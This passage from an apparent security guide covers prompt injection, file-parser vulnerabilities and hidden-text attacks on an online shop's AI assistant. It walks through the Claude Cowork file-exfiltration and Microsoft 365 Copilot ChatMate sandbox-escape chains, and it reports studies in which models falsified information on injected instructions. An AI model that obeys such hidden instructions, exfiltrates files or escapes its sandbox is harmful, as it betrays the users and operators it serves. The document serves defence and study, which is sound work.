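|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible spans | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alternative text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

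"All defences" adds a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage, and the model has to rewrite any sentence that doesn't. This rule probably accounts for most of the improvement on ARIA labels, because the other two checks had little effect there.

Each cleaning step works on the hiding places it was designed for and does almost nothing elsewhere. An operator who only normalised Unicode would have lowered the average by less than four percentage points. Guo and Wei also report using the same prompt in all settings, and it told the model not to follow any instructions in the retrieved text. If so, the 24.9% in the first column is what remained after the model had been told to ignore injections, which is a reason not to rely on such an instruction.

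About half of the attacks that got past the defences were plain commands in the visible text of a page, which cleaning can't remove without removing the content. In another fifth, the user's question resembled the injected task. This would be common in the shop, where customers and malicious tickets would both ask about orders.

Guo and Wei then repeated the test on 2,350 real blog posts, product documents and forum pages, first with the original injections and then with a set that red-teamers had adapted. The adapted set raised the success rate from 22.7% to 28.9% without defences and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all defences in place. Both rates rose by about a quarter, so the defences kept their relative advantage. The test was fairly mild, though, because it excluded attackers who know the system's full prompt, which Guo and Wei leave to future work.

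Removing markup added only 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second, and normalisation added five. Together, they reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points. An automatic detector produced the success rates, but rescoring part of the results by hand changed the average by less than one point. All four models are much older and weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the ranking of the defences is more useful than the rates.

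### Classifiers

A classifier is a program, often a smaller language model, that estimates how likely a text is to contain an injection and blocks it if the likelihood is high. Microsoft sells one called Prompt Shields. Dataconomy (2026) reports that Google uses a separate model to detect malicious prompts to Gemini, but that it missed Miggo's calendar invitation because the text looked innocuous. Users ask Gemini to summarise meetings and create events every day. The request was malicious only because an outsider had written it, which a classifier cannot detect from the text alone without information about its origin.

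Legitimate messages can look suspicious. An online shop's customer may well write "ignore my last message, I gave you the wrong order number". Suppose the shop receives 5,000 messages a day, five of them attacks, and its classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages. It will flag four or five attacks and about 50 legitimate messages a day, so only one flagged message in twelve is an attack. If the shop blocks every flagged message, it turns away about 50 customers a day. If it raises the classifier's threshold to block fewer customers, more attacks get through.

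Tests with fixed lists of known attacks tend to overstate how well a filter will work against someone who is trying to defeat it. When testers study a defence, adjust their attack and try again, they usually find something that passes, as happened with the twelve defences mentioned earlier. Similarly, the security firm SafeBreach reported a calendar attack on Gemini in August 2025, Google added defences, and Miggo got past them a few months later. A classifier is still worth having, since it stops copied attacks and gives the operator a record of attempts.

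### Training, and the newest measured rates

Model developers also train models to ignore instructions in material that the models read on someone's behalf. The shop can't do this training itself, but models differ greatly in how well they ignore such instructions, so it can choose one that does this better.

The fullest recent comparison uses a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and Anthropic published the results in the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts:

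| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Anthropic's models perform best in a table that Anthropic itself published, so the result calls for some caution, although an outside firm designed the test. Schneier concludes that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

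Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, claims results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. It also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some cases, and the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model tested. Resisting instructions in a third party's text is therefore separate from refusing a user's harmful requests, and an operator has to test for both.

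In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against direct injection and a higher one against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Results for a chat window therefore don't carry over to tickets and tools.

A shop would probably run its chat on a small, cheap model. Such models have often been easier to attack, though that may be changing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

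The software around the model can matter as much as its training. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and in 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in browser tests across 129 scenarios. A company that calls a model from its own application can't assume it gets the safeguards in the developer's products, so it should check whether the rate with or without safeguards applies to it.

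### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

A success rate of 1% sounds low. But if each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An even chance takes 69 attempts. If the success rate is 0.1%, it takes 693, which a program can send to a public chat in an afternoon if there is no rate limit.

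Published figures for three models show that real attempts are not independent. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Schneier gives those for GPT-5.6 Sol, and VentureBeat gives those for Claude Opus 4.6, which was operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
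|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

The measured rates are lower because some combinations of attack and task are much easier than others. In an extreme case, one injection in a hundred might work every time and the other 99 never. An injection picked at random would then have a 1% chance of succeeding, whether it was tried once or 100 times. The easy combinations succeed in the first few attempts, so further attempts are mostly on hard ones.

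Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who changes his approach after each failure may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Once he finds wording that works, he can reuse it against other customers and share it. An operator should therefore look for success rates measured over many attempts by attackers who adapt, and use the formula only as a reminder that a small chance of success per attempt can become a large one over many attempts.

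If n independent injection attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, so the true rate there could be as high as 1.5%. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed. By the same rule, the rate would be below 0.05%, but only for attackers like those who took part. He accepts that training has made injection much harder, but still advises against any system in which one success could do irreversible damage.

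### Requests that run up the bill

An attacker can also cost the shop money through the chat without obtaining any data. Model providers charge by the token, so the price of a request depends on how much text the model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A shop would probably choose a cheaper model, but the ratio between the two prices would be similar.

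At these prices, a question with a prompt of 3,000 tokens and a reply of 300 costs 3.6 cents. If a visitor attaches a document of 150,000 tokens and asks for a rewrite of 8,000, the request costs $1.52, or 42 times as much. With a limit of 20 requests an hour, a visitor could run up 72 cents an hour in short questions or $30 in rewrites. The shop's limit on file size does little to help, because a text document of one megabyte can contain more than 200,000 tokens.

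Long conversations are expensive because the model keeps nothing between calls, so the application resends the whole conversation with every message. If each exchange adds 1,000 tokens, the application sends 50,000 tokens with the fiftieth message and 1,275,000 over the whole conversation. That input costs about $10, compared with 40 cents for 50 separate questions. Some providers discount repeated text, which reduces the difference. Tool calls add to the cost because each one makes the application call the model again with the full prompt, and an injection that keeps the model looking up orders can cause many of these calls.

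Attackers may act out of spite or to use a model for other work for free. The Hacker News lists two related attacks on AI tools. One abused a feature of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, to use up a victim's computing quota on outside work. The other involved the code editor Cursor and Amazon's Bedrock service, and let non-administrators change spending controls.

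For these reasons, the shop has to limit tokens as well as requests. Before each call, the code counts the tokens in the prompt, adds the maximum reply length, and refuses the call if the total exceeds what remains of the visitor's allowance. Afterwards it replaces this estimate with the actual count. It also caps tool calls per message. A limit on requests is still necessary, because thousands of short messages use few tokens but give an attacker thousands of attempts at injection.

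Visitors without a login can get a new allowance by starting a new session, so the shop also needs a daily limit for the whole service. However, an attacker can then shut the assistant down for everyone by using up that limit. The shop can set an alarm well below the limit and show customers a contact form if usage reaches it.

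## Uploaded files as an attack on the software that opens them

The shop's software receives the kettle customer's PDF invoice, names it, stores it, identifies its type, unpacks it and converts it to text before the model processes any of it. A malicious file can exploit a fault in any of these steps. The model plays no part in such an attack, so choosing one that resists prompt injection doesn't help.

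MITRE's *CWE-434* describes the general weakness of a product that accepts dangerous types of file and processes them automatically. In its example, a website lets visitors upload pictures but doesn't check the file type. An attacker uploads a program in PHP, a language that many web servers run, and then opens its address in a browser. The server runs the program, and the attacker can use it to give the server further commands.

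The shop checks file types, but services that let people "chat with" their documents have a larger attack surface than an ordinary upload form. A contact form can store an attachment until an employee opens it, while the assistant opens every file immediately because it needs the text to answer a question about, say, an invoice. Users also expect such services to accept many formats, and each format needs its own parser, the code that reads a file's structure. Parsers often run inside the application, where they can access its passwords. In the shop, a fault in the PDF parser could give a stranger both the key the shop uses to pay for the model and the password to the account that reads every order.

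### Receiving, naming and storing

The browser sends each file with a name and a label for its type, and the sender controls both. OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet* therefore recommends a short list of allowed extensions, plus a check of the file's first bytes, which differ between formats. It warns that neither check is enough alone. For example, a careless test for ".jpg" anywhere in the name also accepts "photo.jpg.php".

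The first bytes can't distinguish a Word document from other ZIP archives, because a DOCX file is a ZIP archive of XML files (XML is a text format for structured data). The shop's code has to look inside for the parts that a Word document must contain. It should also tell the extraction library which parser to use. Otherwise, some libraries choose one by inspecting the contents, so a file that the shop accepted as a PDF could go to a parser for a format that the shop never meant to allow.

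File names can also do harm. In a file path, two dots and a slash mean "go up one folder". If the code adds the customer's file name to the path of the upload folder, a name with several of these sequences can lead anywhere on the disk. This is called path traversal, and an attacker can use it to overwrite a program or settings file that the server later loads. The application can prevent this by storing each file under a random name it generates. The database can keep the original name as a label, though it is still untrusted input.

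OWASP recommends storing uploads on a separate machine, or at least outside the folders that the web server publishes, which would have stopped the PHP attack. It also advises accepting files only from authorised users. The shop can't do that without adding a login, so it needs to limit uploads per session and should delete files soon after use.

A file can also contain other files with unsafe names. OSV's *GHSA-gm8q-m8mv-jj5m* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes this problem in Unstructured, a library that prepares documents for language models. The library saved attachments from Outlook message files under the names given in the message. If an operator had switched on attachment processing, an attacker could write files outside the intended folder and run code by overwriting a scheduled job. Unstructured's *fix* strips the folder path and control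 characters from each name.

The fix also changes how the library handles ordinary emails, a change the advisory doesn't mention. The shop accepts no Outlook files in its chat, but it should still upgrade if its nightly job uses this library to read customers' emails. MITRE's *Unstructured has Path Traversal via Malicious MSG Attachment* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that found no exploitation. CISA made the assessment less than two hours after the record appeared, so it is weak evidence that nobody has used the flaw.

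Unpacking a ZIP archive carries the same risk, which developers call Zip Slip. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-24770 Detail* reports it in version 0.23.1 of RAGFlow, an engine for retrieval-augmented generation. RAGFlow fetched the archive from an external server and used the file names in it without checking them, so checking only users' uploads would have missed the problem.

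### Files that grow when opened

The compression method in most ZIP files can shrink very repetitive data by a factor of about 1,000. A 10-megabyte DOCX can therefore act as a decompression bomb, unpacking to about 10 gigabytes and filling the server's memory or disk.

XML allows a similar attack, known as "billion laughs", without compression. An XML document can define abbreviations, called entities, and can use one entity to define another. Suppose the first entity stands for a three-letter word, and each of nine more stands for ten copies of the one before. The last entity then stands for 10⁹ copies of the word, so a file smaller than a kilobyte can expand to three gigabytes.

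Images can do the same. A single-coloured picture of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels fits in a file of about a megabyte but takes up 3.6 gigabytes of memory at four bytes per pixel.

OWASP advises operators to apply the size limit to the unpacked data. An attacker may have falsified the size that an archive declares, so the code should count the bytes as it unpacks them and stop at the limit. For an image, it can read the dimensions and reject a very large picture before decoding it. Memory and time limits on the parser catch what these checks miss.

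### Documents that make the server fetch things

An XML entity can also stand for something outside the document, such as a file on the server or a web address. A parser that follows these references fetches the content and inserts it into the document. In an XML external entity injection (XXE) attack, the attacker uses this feature to read the server's files or to make the server send requests to internal machines that the attacker can't reach. The second effect is called server-side request forgery.

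A chat assistant may make the stolen data easy to collect. If the parser inserts a settings file containing passwords into the extracted text, the application adds that text to the prompt, and the attacker only has to ask the assistant what the document contains.

The shop doesn't accept XML files, but its parsers still read XML, because every DOCX contains it and a PDF can include an XML form in a format called XFA. The August 2025 advisory *CVE-2025-54988* (Allison, 2025) describes an XXE flaw in how these forms are handled by Apache Tika, an open-source library that extracts text from many kinds of file. An attacker could use a PDF containing such a form to read sensitive data or make the server send requests to internal or outside machines.

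The August advisory named only Tika's PDF module. In December, Allison's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) corrected it, explaining that the attack came in through the PDF module but the fault was in Tika's core. Operators who had upgraded only the module were still vulnerable until they also upgraded the core to version 3.2.2 or later. They could have remained exposed for more than three months after following the first advisory.

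This flaw has at least three published severity scores on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. OSV's *CVE-2025-54988* (2025) gives 8.4, OSV's *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) gives 9.8, and The Hacker News' *Critical XXE Bug CVE-2025-66516 (CVSS 10.0) Hits Apache Tika, Requires Urgent Patch* (2025) reports 10.0. The two OSV scores differ only in that the lower one is rated for an attacker who needs local access and the higher one for an attacker who can work over a network. The network rating is the right one for a service like the shop's, where anyone can send a PDF through the chat.

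The direct remedy for XXE is to switch off external entities in the XML parser. Blocking the parser's outgoing connections stops the forced requests even if a developer forgets that setting.

### Memory errors in image and PDF libraries

Many image and PDF libraries are written in C or C++, which don't automatically keep a program within the memory it has reserved. If a file supplies more data than a faulty decoder has made room for, the decoder overwrites neighbouring memory with the excess. An attacker can build a file that uses this flaw to make the program run the attacker's code. Operating systems make such attacks harder by placing data at random memory addresses, so the attacker has to guess which address to target.

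vLLM, a program that companies use to run models on their own servers, had a flaw that weakened this protection. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an invalid image produced an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM returned the message to the sender. This cut the number of guesses from four billion to about eight. The attacker could then exploit a second fault, in a decoder for the JPEG 2000 image format, to run commands on the server. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), the attacker delivers the second step through a link to a malicious video.

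The leaked address would have looked like a minor fault without the second fault, which is a good reason to list error messages as exit points. The shop has a provider run the model, but its own code resizes images before sending them on, so it also has an image library to protect. It can accept only JPEG and PNG, switch off the decoders for other formats and return the same fixed message for every failure. It still needs to install updates promptly, because the decoders for common formats can have memory errors too.

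### Pickles and model files

Programs often save a data structure to a file and rebuild it later. The rebuilding is called deserialisation. Loading a file in Python's pickle format is dangerous if it comes from a stranger, because the file can contain instructions that Python carries out while loading it.

Even a PDF reader can have this fault. pdfminer.six, a library that extracts text from PDFs, stores its character tables as pickles, and a PDF can name the table it needs. MITRE's *pdfminer.six vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted PDF Input* (2025) explains that a malicious PDF could name a pickle in a different folder, and the library would load it and run any code inside.

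On Linux, the attacker must first get the pickle onto the server at a path he knows, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1762* (2026). The attack is easier on Windows, where a path can point to another machine on the network. A service that keeps uploads under their original names in a predictable folder could make the Linux attack possible. Random file names and a list of allowed extensions would both make it harder.

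Some services accept whole models, for example so that customers can run versions they have trained. Developers have often distributed models as pickles. In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied flaws in open-source software for language models. They found that unsafe deserialisation during model loading was the most common flaw in the handling of model files, prompt templates and datasets.

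Newer formats such as safetensors and GGUF store a model's numbers without Python code that runs on loading. Operators should prefer them to pickles, but the software that reads them can still have memory errors. NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail* describes one in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. When Ollama converted a GGUF file that declared more data than it contained, it read past the end of the data and could copy whatever came next in memory into the new model, including passwords, system prompts and other users' conversations. The attacker could then tell Ollama to upload the new model to his own server.

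Neither the conversion nor the upload required a login. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but many operators have opened it to the internet.

| Software | Affected versions | CVSS score | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Tika core | 1.13 to 3.2.1 | 8.4 to 10.0, depending on the source | The parser follows external entities in a PDF's XML form |
| Unstructured | Before 0.18.18 | 9.8 | The library uses attachment names without cleaning them |
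| vLLM | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | 9.8 | An error message reveals a memory address, and an image decoder has a memory error |
| pdfminer.six | Before 20251107 | 8.6 | A PDF can choose which pickle the library loads |
| Ollama | Before 0.17.1 | 8.8 (on the newer CVSS 4.0 scale) | The program trusts the data sizes that a model file declares |

The score of 8.6 for pdfminer.six is based on an attack that requires local access and some action by a user, such as opening the file. A service that automatically parses every upload meets both conditions for the attacker, so the flaw may be more serious there than the score indicates.

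All five faults are of familiar kinds. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied a wider set of advisories and also found no new class of coding weakness specific to language models. Fixes exist for all five faults, but operators are often slow to install them. Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 publicly reachable services built on such software and found that 45.6% had at least one known, remotely exploitable flaw.

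### Files that staff download later

An employee may download the kettle invoice to check it days after the customer sent it. Even if the file did nothing to the server, it can then attack the employee's computer, for example through a flaw in Word or a PDF viewer. If the shop also accepted web pages as uploads, a script in one could run in the employee's browser and act with the employee's login.

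The UK's Department for Education tells developers to ignore the names users give files and to send each file with a fixed name, labelled as plain text. A browser that follows the label won't run the file as a web page. Serving uploads from a separate web address adds protection, because a script there can't use the employee's login to the staff console. The shop should also scan a file again when someone downloads it, because the scanner may have been updated since to recognise new malware.

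### What scanning, type checks, rebuilding and isolation achieve

Malware scanning mainly finds files already identified as harmful. OWASP's *File Storage* requirements include scanning to keep out "known malicious content". Scanning protects staff from common malware, but a PDF built to exploit one parser will probably match nothing in the scanner's records. OWASP also warns that public scanning services can leak data, which matters for invoices with customers' names and addresses.

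Checking file types limits which parsers an attacker can reach. If the shop accepts only PDF, DOCX and two image formats, an attacker shouldn't be able to reach a flaw in its library's spreadsheet parser. The check doesn't stop the attacks on Tika and pdfminer.six, because those files really are PDFs.

Rebuilding a file, also called content disarm and reconstruction, means copying its text, pictures and layout into a new file and leaving out scripts, macros, forms and embedded files. OPSWAT, which sells software for this, notes that OWASP has added the method to its recommendations. For images, the equivalent is to decode the picture and save it again. Rebuilding gives the parser and the staff a simpler file, and it can remove malicious parts that no scanner recognises. But it can remove things a customer needs, such as a digital signature. The rebuilding software also has to parse the original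 file first, so it can have the same kinds of flaw as any other parser.

An isolated parser runs as a separate program with no passwords, no network access and permission to read only the file it is parsing. An XXE attack then can't read secrets or send requests, and a decompression bomb crashes only that program. MITRE rates the effectiveness of such isolation as limited, because it depends on the sandbox and the rest of the application may still be open to attack. An attacker who takes over the parser can still choose the text it returns. The attacker may also see other customers' files if the same program handles them, so the shop should start a fresh copy for every upload.

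Isolation would help the shop most, because its text extraction now runs with all the application's rights. It is also the only one of the four that limits the damage from an undiscovered parser flaw.

A file can pass all four checks and still mislead the model. An invoice can be a genuine PDF without malware or scripts, and an isolated parser can extract its text correctly. If that text includes a false claim that the shop has already approved a full refund, the claim goes into the prompt with the rest.

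## Instructions and false content hidden in uploaded files

When an employee opens the kettle customer's invoice, Word or a PDF viewer displays it as a page. The model receives the same file as plain text from an extraction library. The two programs read different parts of the file and apply different rules to them, so the employee and the model may get different content. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) calls such a difference an extraction divergence.

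A DOCX file is a ZIP archive in which one XML file holds the body text and others hold the headers, footers, footnotes and comments. The body text consists of runs, which are stretches of characters with the same formatting. To draw the page, Word gathers text from all these files, leaves out runs marked as hidden, and applies colours and sizes. An extraction library may read only the body and ignore its formatting, so it returns the hidden runs and misses any footer.

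An attacker can use these differences to show the model text that human readers don't see, or to hide text from the model that they do. Such a file is valid and contains no malware, so the defences against malicious files described earlier don't stop it.

### Text that reaches only the model

Hidden text is an ordinary feature of Word. Li found it in 7% of 1,000 Word documents from public collections, so a business that rejected every file containing it would turn away many honest customers.

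An attacker can hide text from human readers by writing it in white one-point type on a white page. Most text-extraction libraries discard colour and font size, so the model receives it as ordinary text. In a PDF, an attacker can also place text beyond the edge of the page or use a drawing mode that makes the characters invisible.

Alternative text is a description attached to a picture, mainly for blind readers whose software reads it aloud. Word doesn't show it on the page, but some text-extraction libraries return it, so a model may receive text that the reader doesn't see. Comments can cause the same problem if the reader has hidden them, or if a spreadsheet shows them only when the pointer is over a cell.

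An attacker can alter a PDF's fonts so that the model receives different text from what the page shows. A PDF page stores codes for its characters. The font supplies a shape for each code, and a separate table maps each code to a letter so that people can search and copy the text. The viewer draws the shape, while the extraction library usually relies on the table. If an attacker makes the two disagree, the page can show a warranty of one year while the model receives nine. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) points to earlier research that used malicious fonts in this way.

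Hidden text as short as two letters can reverse the meaning of a visible word. In one of Li's documents, the hidden run "un" comes directly before the visible word "authorized". All six Word libraries that Li tested join neighbouring runs, so a library that also returns hidden runs produces "unauthorized". A filter that checks the extracted text is unlikely to flag this because it is an ordinary English word.

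### Text that reaches only the human reader

Li describes a pump manual whose footer gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. A library that reads only the body omits this limit. Every sentence in the model's summary can then be correct, and the reader has no sign that anything is missing. Footers occur in 56% of the Word documents in Li's sample, and footnotes in 13%.

Some libraries also drop tracked insertions, which Word shows in colour until somebody accepts them. If a supplier inserts "not" into a contract this way, the shop's employee sees the word but the model never receives it.

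A text extractor returns nothing for a scanned invoice, so many services add optical character recognition (OCR), which reads letters from an image, or pass the picture to a model that accepts images. An instruction in the picture then reaches the model without passing through the text extractor, so a filter on the extracted text misses it. Any check on the shop's image uploads should examine the resized picture that the model receives, because shrinking can change which details are legible.

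To find out which libraries return what, Li placed a unique string in each part of a test document that can hold text, ran ten widely used libraries and searched their output for the strings. Across Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Li found 19 places where at least one library returned text that a person doesn't see in the default view, and 12 where at least one dropped text that a person does see. For Word documents, the counts were:

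| Library | Invisible places it returned | Visible places it dropped |
|---|---|---|
| python-docx | 1 | 6 |
| Unstructured | 1 | 6 |
| Docling | 1 | 4 |
| docx2python | 2 | 4 |
| markitdown | 2 | 3 |
| Apache Tika/POI | 3 | 1 |

Tika reads almost everything in the file, so it keeps the footers but also returns more hidden text. This tradeoff tends to hold across libraries, so the shop can't solve the problem by switching, but it is useful to know which kind of error its own library makes.

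### A misleading file with no instruction in it

Li then tested whether these differences mislead real products. The altered documents contained no instructions at all, only false or missing facts. Li gave them to four chat assistants with a request for a summary, and to four coding agents with an ordinary task such as finding the total on an invoice. An attack succeeded if the answer adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy. For a false security certificate in hidden text and a safety limit in a footer, the successes in ten trials were:

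| Product | Hidden certificate | Missing footer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | 10 | 6 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 0 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 10 | 10 |
| OpenAI Codex | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 0 |
| Google Antigravity | 0 | 10 |

Across all five kinds of attack, 64% of 400 trials succeeded. ChatGPT resisted both attacks in the table, but two others succeeded against it in every trial. One used a spreadsheet cell that stores 1,000,000 and displays $1,000. The other used a slide whose text boxes the software reads in the wrong order, which turns "Contractor indemnifies Client" into its opposite.

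Li used only a few documents for each attack, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often such files would work in general. The differences between products are more informative. Claude's chat assistant adopted the false reading in 80% of trials, but Claude Code did so in only 24% because it often unpacked the file and inspected its parts.

In a separate test, Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the output of one extraction library. All three gave the false answer in every trial, but gave the correct one when Li supplied text from a clean document. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the invoice's line items, but the library had inflated those by the same factor, so they still added up to the total.

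A better model therefore helps little against these files. Models resist prompt injection by declining to follow instructions, and these files contain false content but no instructions. For the same reason, a classifier trained to recognise injections has nothing to detect.

### Instructions in the source document

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, studied what happens once an instruction in a document has reached the model. They had five models perform six tasks that involved producing compliance documents from source material, such as a hazard summary from a supplier's safety data sheet or a customs classification from a shipping manifest. They either hid an instruction at a random point in the source document or appended it to the prompt. The instructions told the model to ignore part of its task, omit information, falsify it, break the required format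 or disclose something confidential. A program counted successful attacks by searching the output for telltale strings.

Of 3,000 injections, 65.1% succeeded. The rate was 57.0% for those in the source document and 73.2% for those appended to the prompt. Watson and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to text close to the point where they start writing. But an appended instruction is also outside the document, where the user's own request would be, and this could also explain the difference. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Under either, the shop is better off placing a customer's file before the employee's question in the prompt than after it.

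The averages hide large differences between models. Three small open models followed between 84% and 90% of the injections, GPT-4o followed 55.8%, and Anthropic's model, which the paper calls both Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 5, followed 10.7%. An operator with a current model can expect a rate closer to 10.7%. The documents were also synthetic, and the models received them as text files, so the study measures how often models follow injections in text that has already been extracted, not how well the hiding works.

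Instructions to falsify information worked best in every task. Anthropic's model almost never obeyed an instruction to change the format or ignore its task, but it falsified information in 45% of trials, and GPT-4o did so in all of them. Watson and colleagues think such an instruction looks like the corrections users make all the time. They recommend checking facts against more than one source. For refunds, the shop can easily do this by taking the price from the order database and never from the customer's invoice.

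Noticing an injection doesn't always prevent the damage. In one run, Anthropic's model correctly reported a suspicious confidential section in a supplier's offer but copied the confidential reference number into its warning.

### Claude Cowork

Hidden text can lead to more than a wrong answer if the assistant can run programs. In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which shows how a Word document could make Cowork steal the user's files.

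The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* describes an attack that starts when a user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential files. The user then adds a Word document from the internet that is disguised as a "skill", a file that teaches the agent how to do a task. The document contains an injection in white one-point type. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with this skill, the injection makes Claude upload the largest file to Anthropic's file service with the attacker's access key, which puts the file in the attacker's account. The user never has to approve the upload.

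The attack was probably easier because a skill is supposed to contain instructions. PromptArmor first tested Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model, but Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time, also followed instructions injected into a document.

As a safeguard against this kind of theft, Cowork by default allowed connections only to listed internet domains. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the upload went through because Anthropic's own domain was on the list. The safeguard did not check whose account would receive the data.

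Anthropic already knew of the weakness. The Decoder reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in Claude's chat service. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) traces it to Claude Code in October 2025. PromptArmor complains that Anthropic acknowledged the flaw and advised users not to give the agent access to sensitive files, but did not fix it. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that after the demonstration, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access.

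### ChatMate

In August 2026, researchers from the security firm Rubrik presented ChatMate, a longer attack chain against Microsoft 365 Copilot that also starts with white text in a Word document. According to *Phantom Keystrokes*, Rubrik's own account (Fiehler, 2026), an employee uploads the document for some ordinary task, and the hidden text causes the assistant to run the attacker's code in its code interpreter. The interpreter is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the assistant runs small programs to analyse data or build spreadsheets.

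The code gained more rights inside the sandbox, then used a flaw in the surrounding cloud infrastructure to break out onto the underlying server. Unlike the sandbox, the server had an internet connection, which the code used to open a two-way channel to the attacker. The attacker could then type prompts into the employee's session and read the answers. Copilot answered using the employee's access rights, while the employee saw only a harmless reply about the document.

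Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in April and paid a $48,000 reward, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*. Customers had nothing to install. Microsoft rates the flaw critical in its advisory. In an interview that Rubrik sponsored, the head of Rubrik's research team told SiliconANGLE that the attack potentially exposed files in a customer's SharePoint and OneDrive (*AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security*, 2026).

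The public record of the flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-32193* (2026), lists it as a path traversal in Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service. The description doesn't mention Copilot or documents, so an analyst who read only this entry would have no reason to connect the flaw with a file upload.

Microsoft's repair closed only one way out of the sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that researchers at Cato AI Labs later used a different method to send confidential data out of Copilot's code interpreter. Microsoft patched that flaw in September. The attack arrived by email, so the victim didn't have to upload a file.

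The shop assistant does not run code for the model, so neither the Cowork chain nor ChatMate would work against it as described. Instructions hidden in an uploaded file could still affect its replies and order lookups.

### Who uploads the file and who asks about it

If the user asking the question also uploaded the file, the attack is close to direct injection. Hidden text adds little to what the user could have typed, and the user has no one to deceive by making it white.

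The exception is a service that checks only what people type. If the shop added an injection classifier to the chat box alone, an attacker could get around it by putting the injection in a PDF. The application code should therefore extract the text from uploaded files and apply the same checks to all text that enters the prompt.

When a staff member asks about a customer's attachment, the assistant processes the file with the staff member's privileges. An instruction hidden in the kettle invoice could make the assistant look up other customers' orders or write a reply that causes problems in the employee's browser. Summarising an attachment doesn't require an order lookup, so the staff console could make that model call without giving the model any tools.

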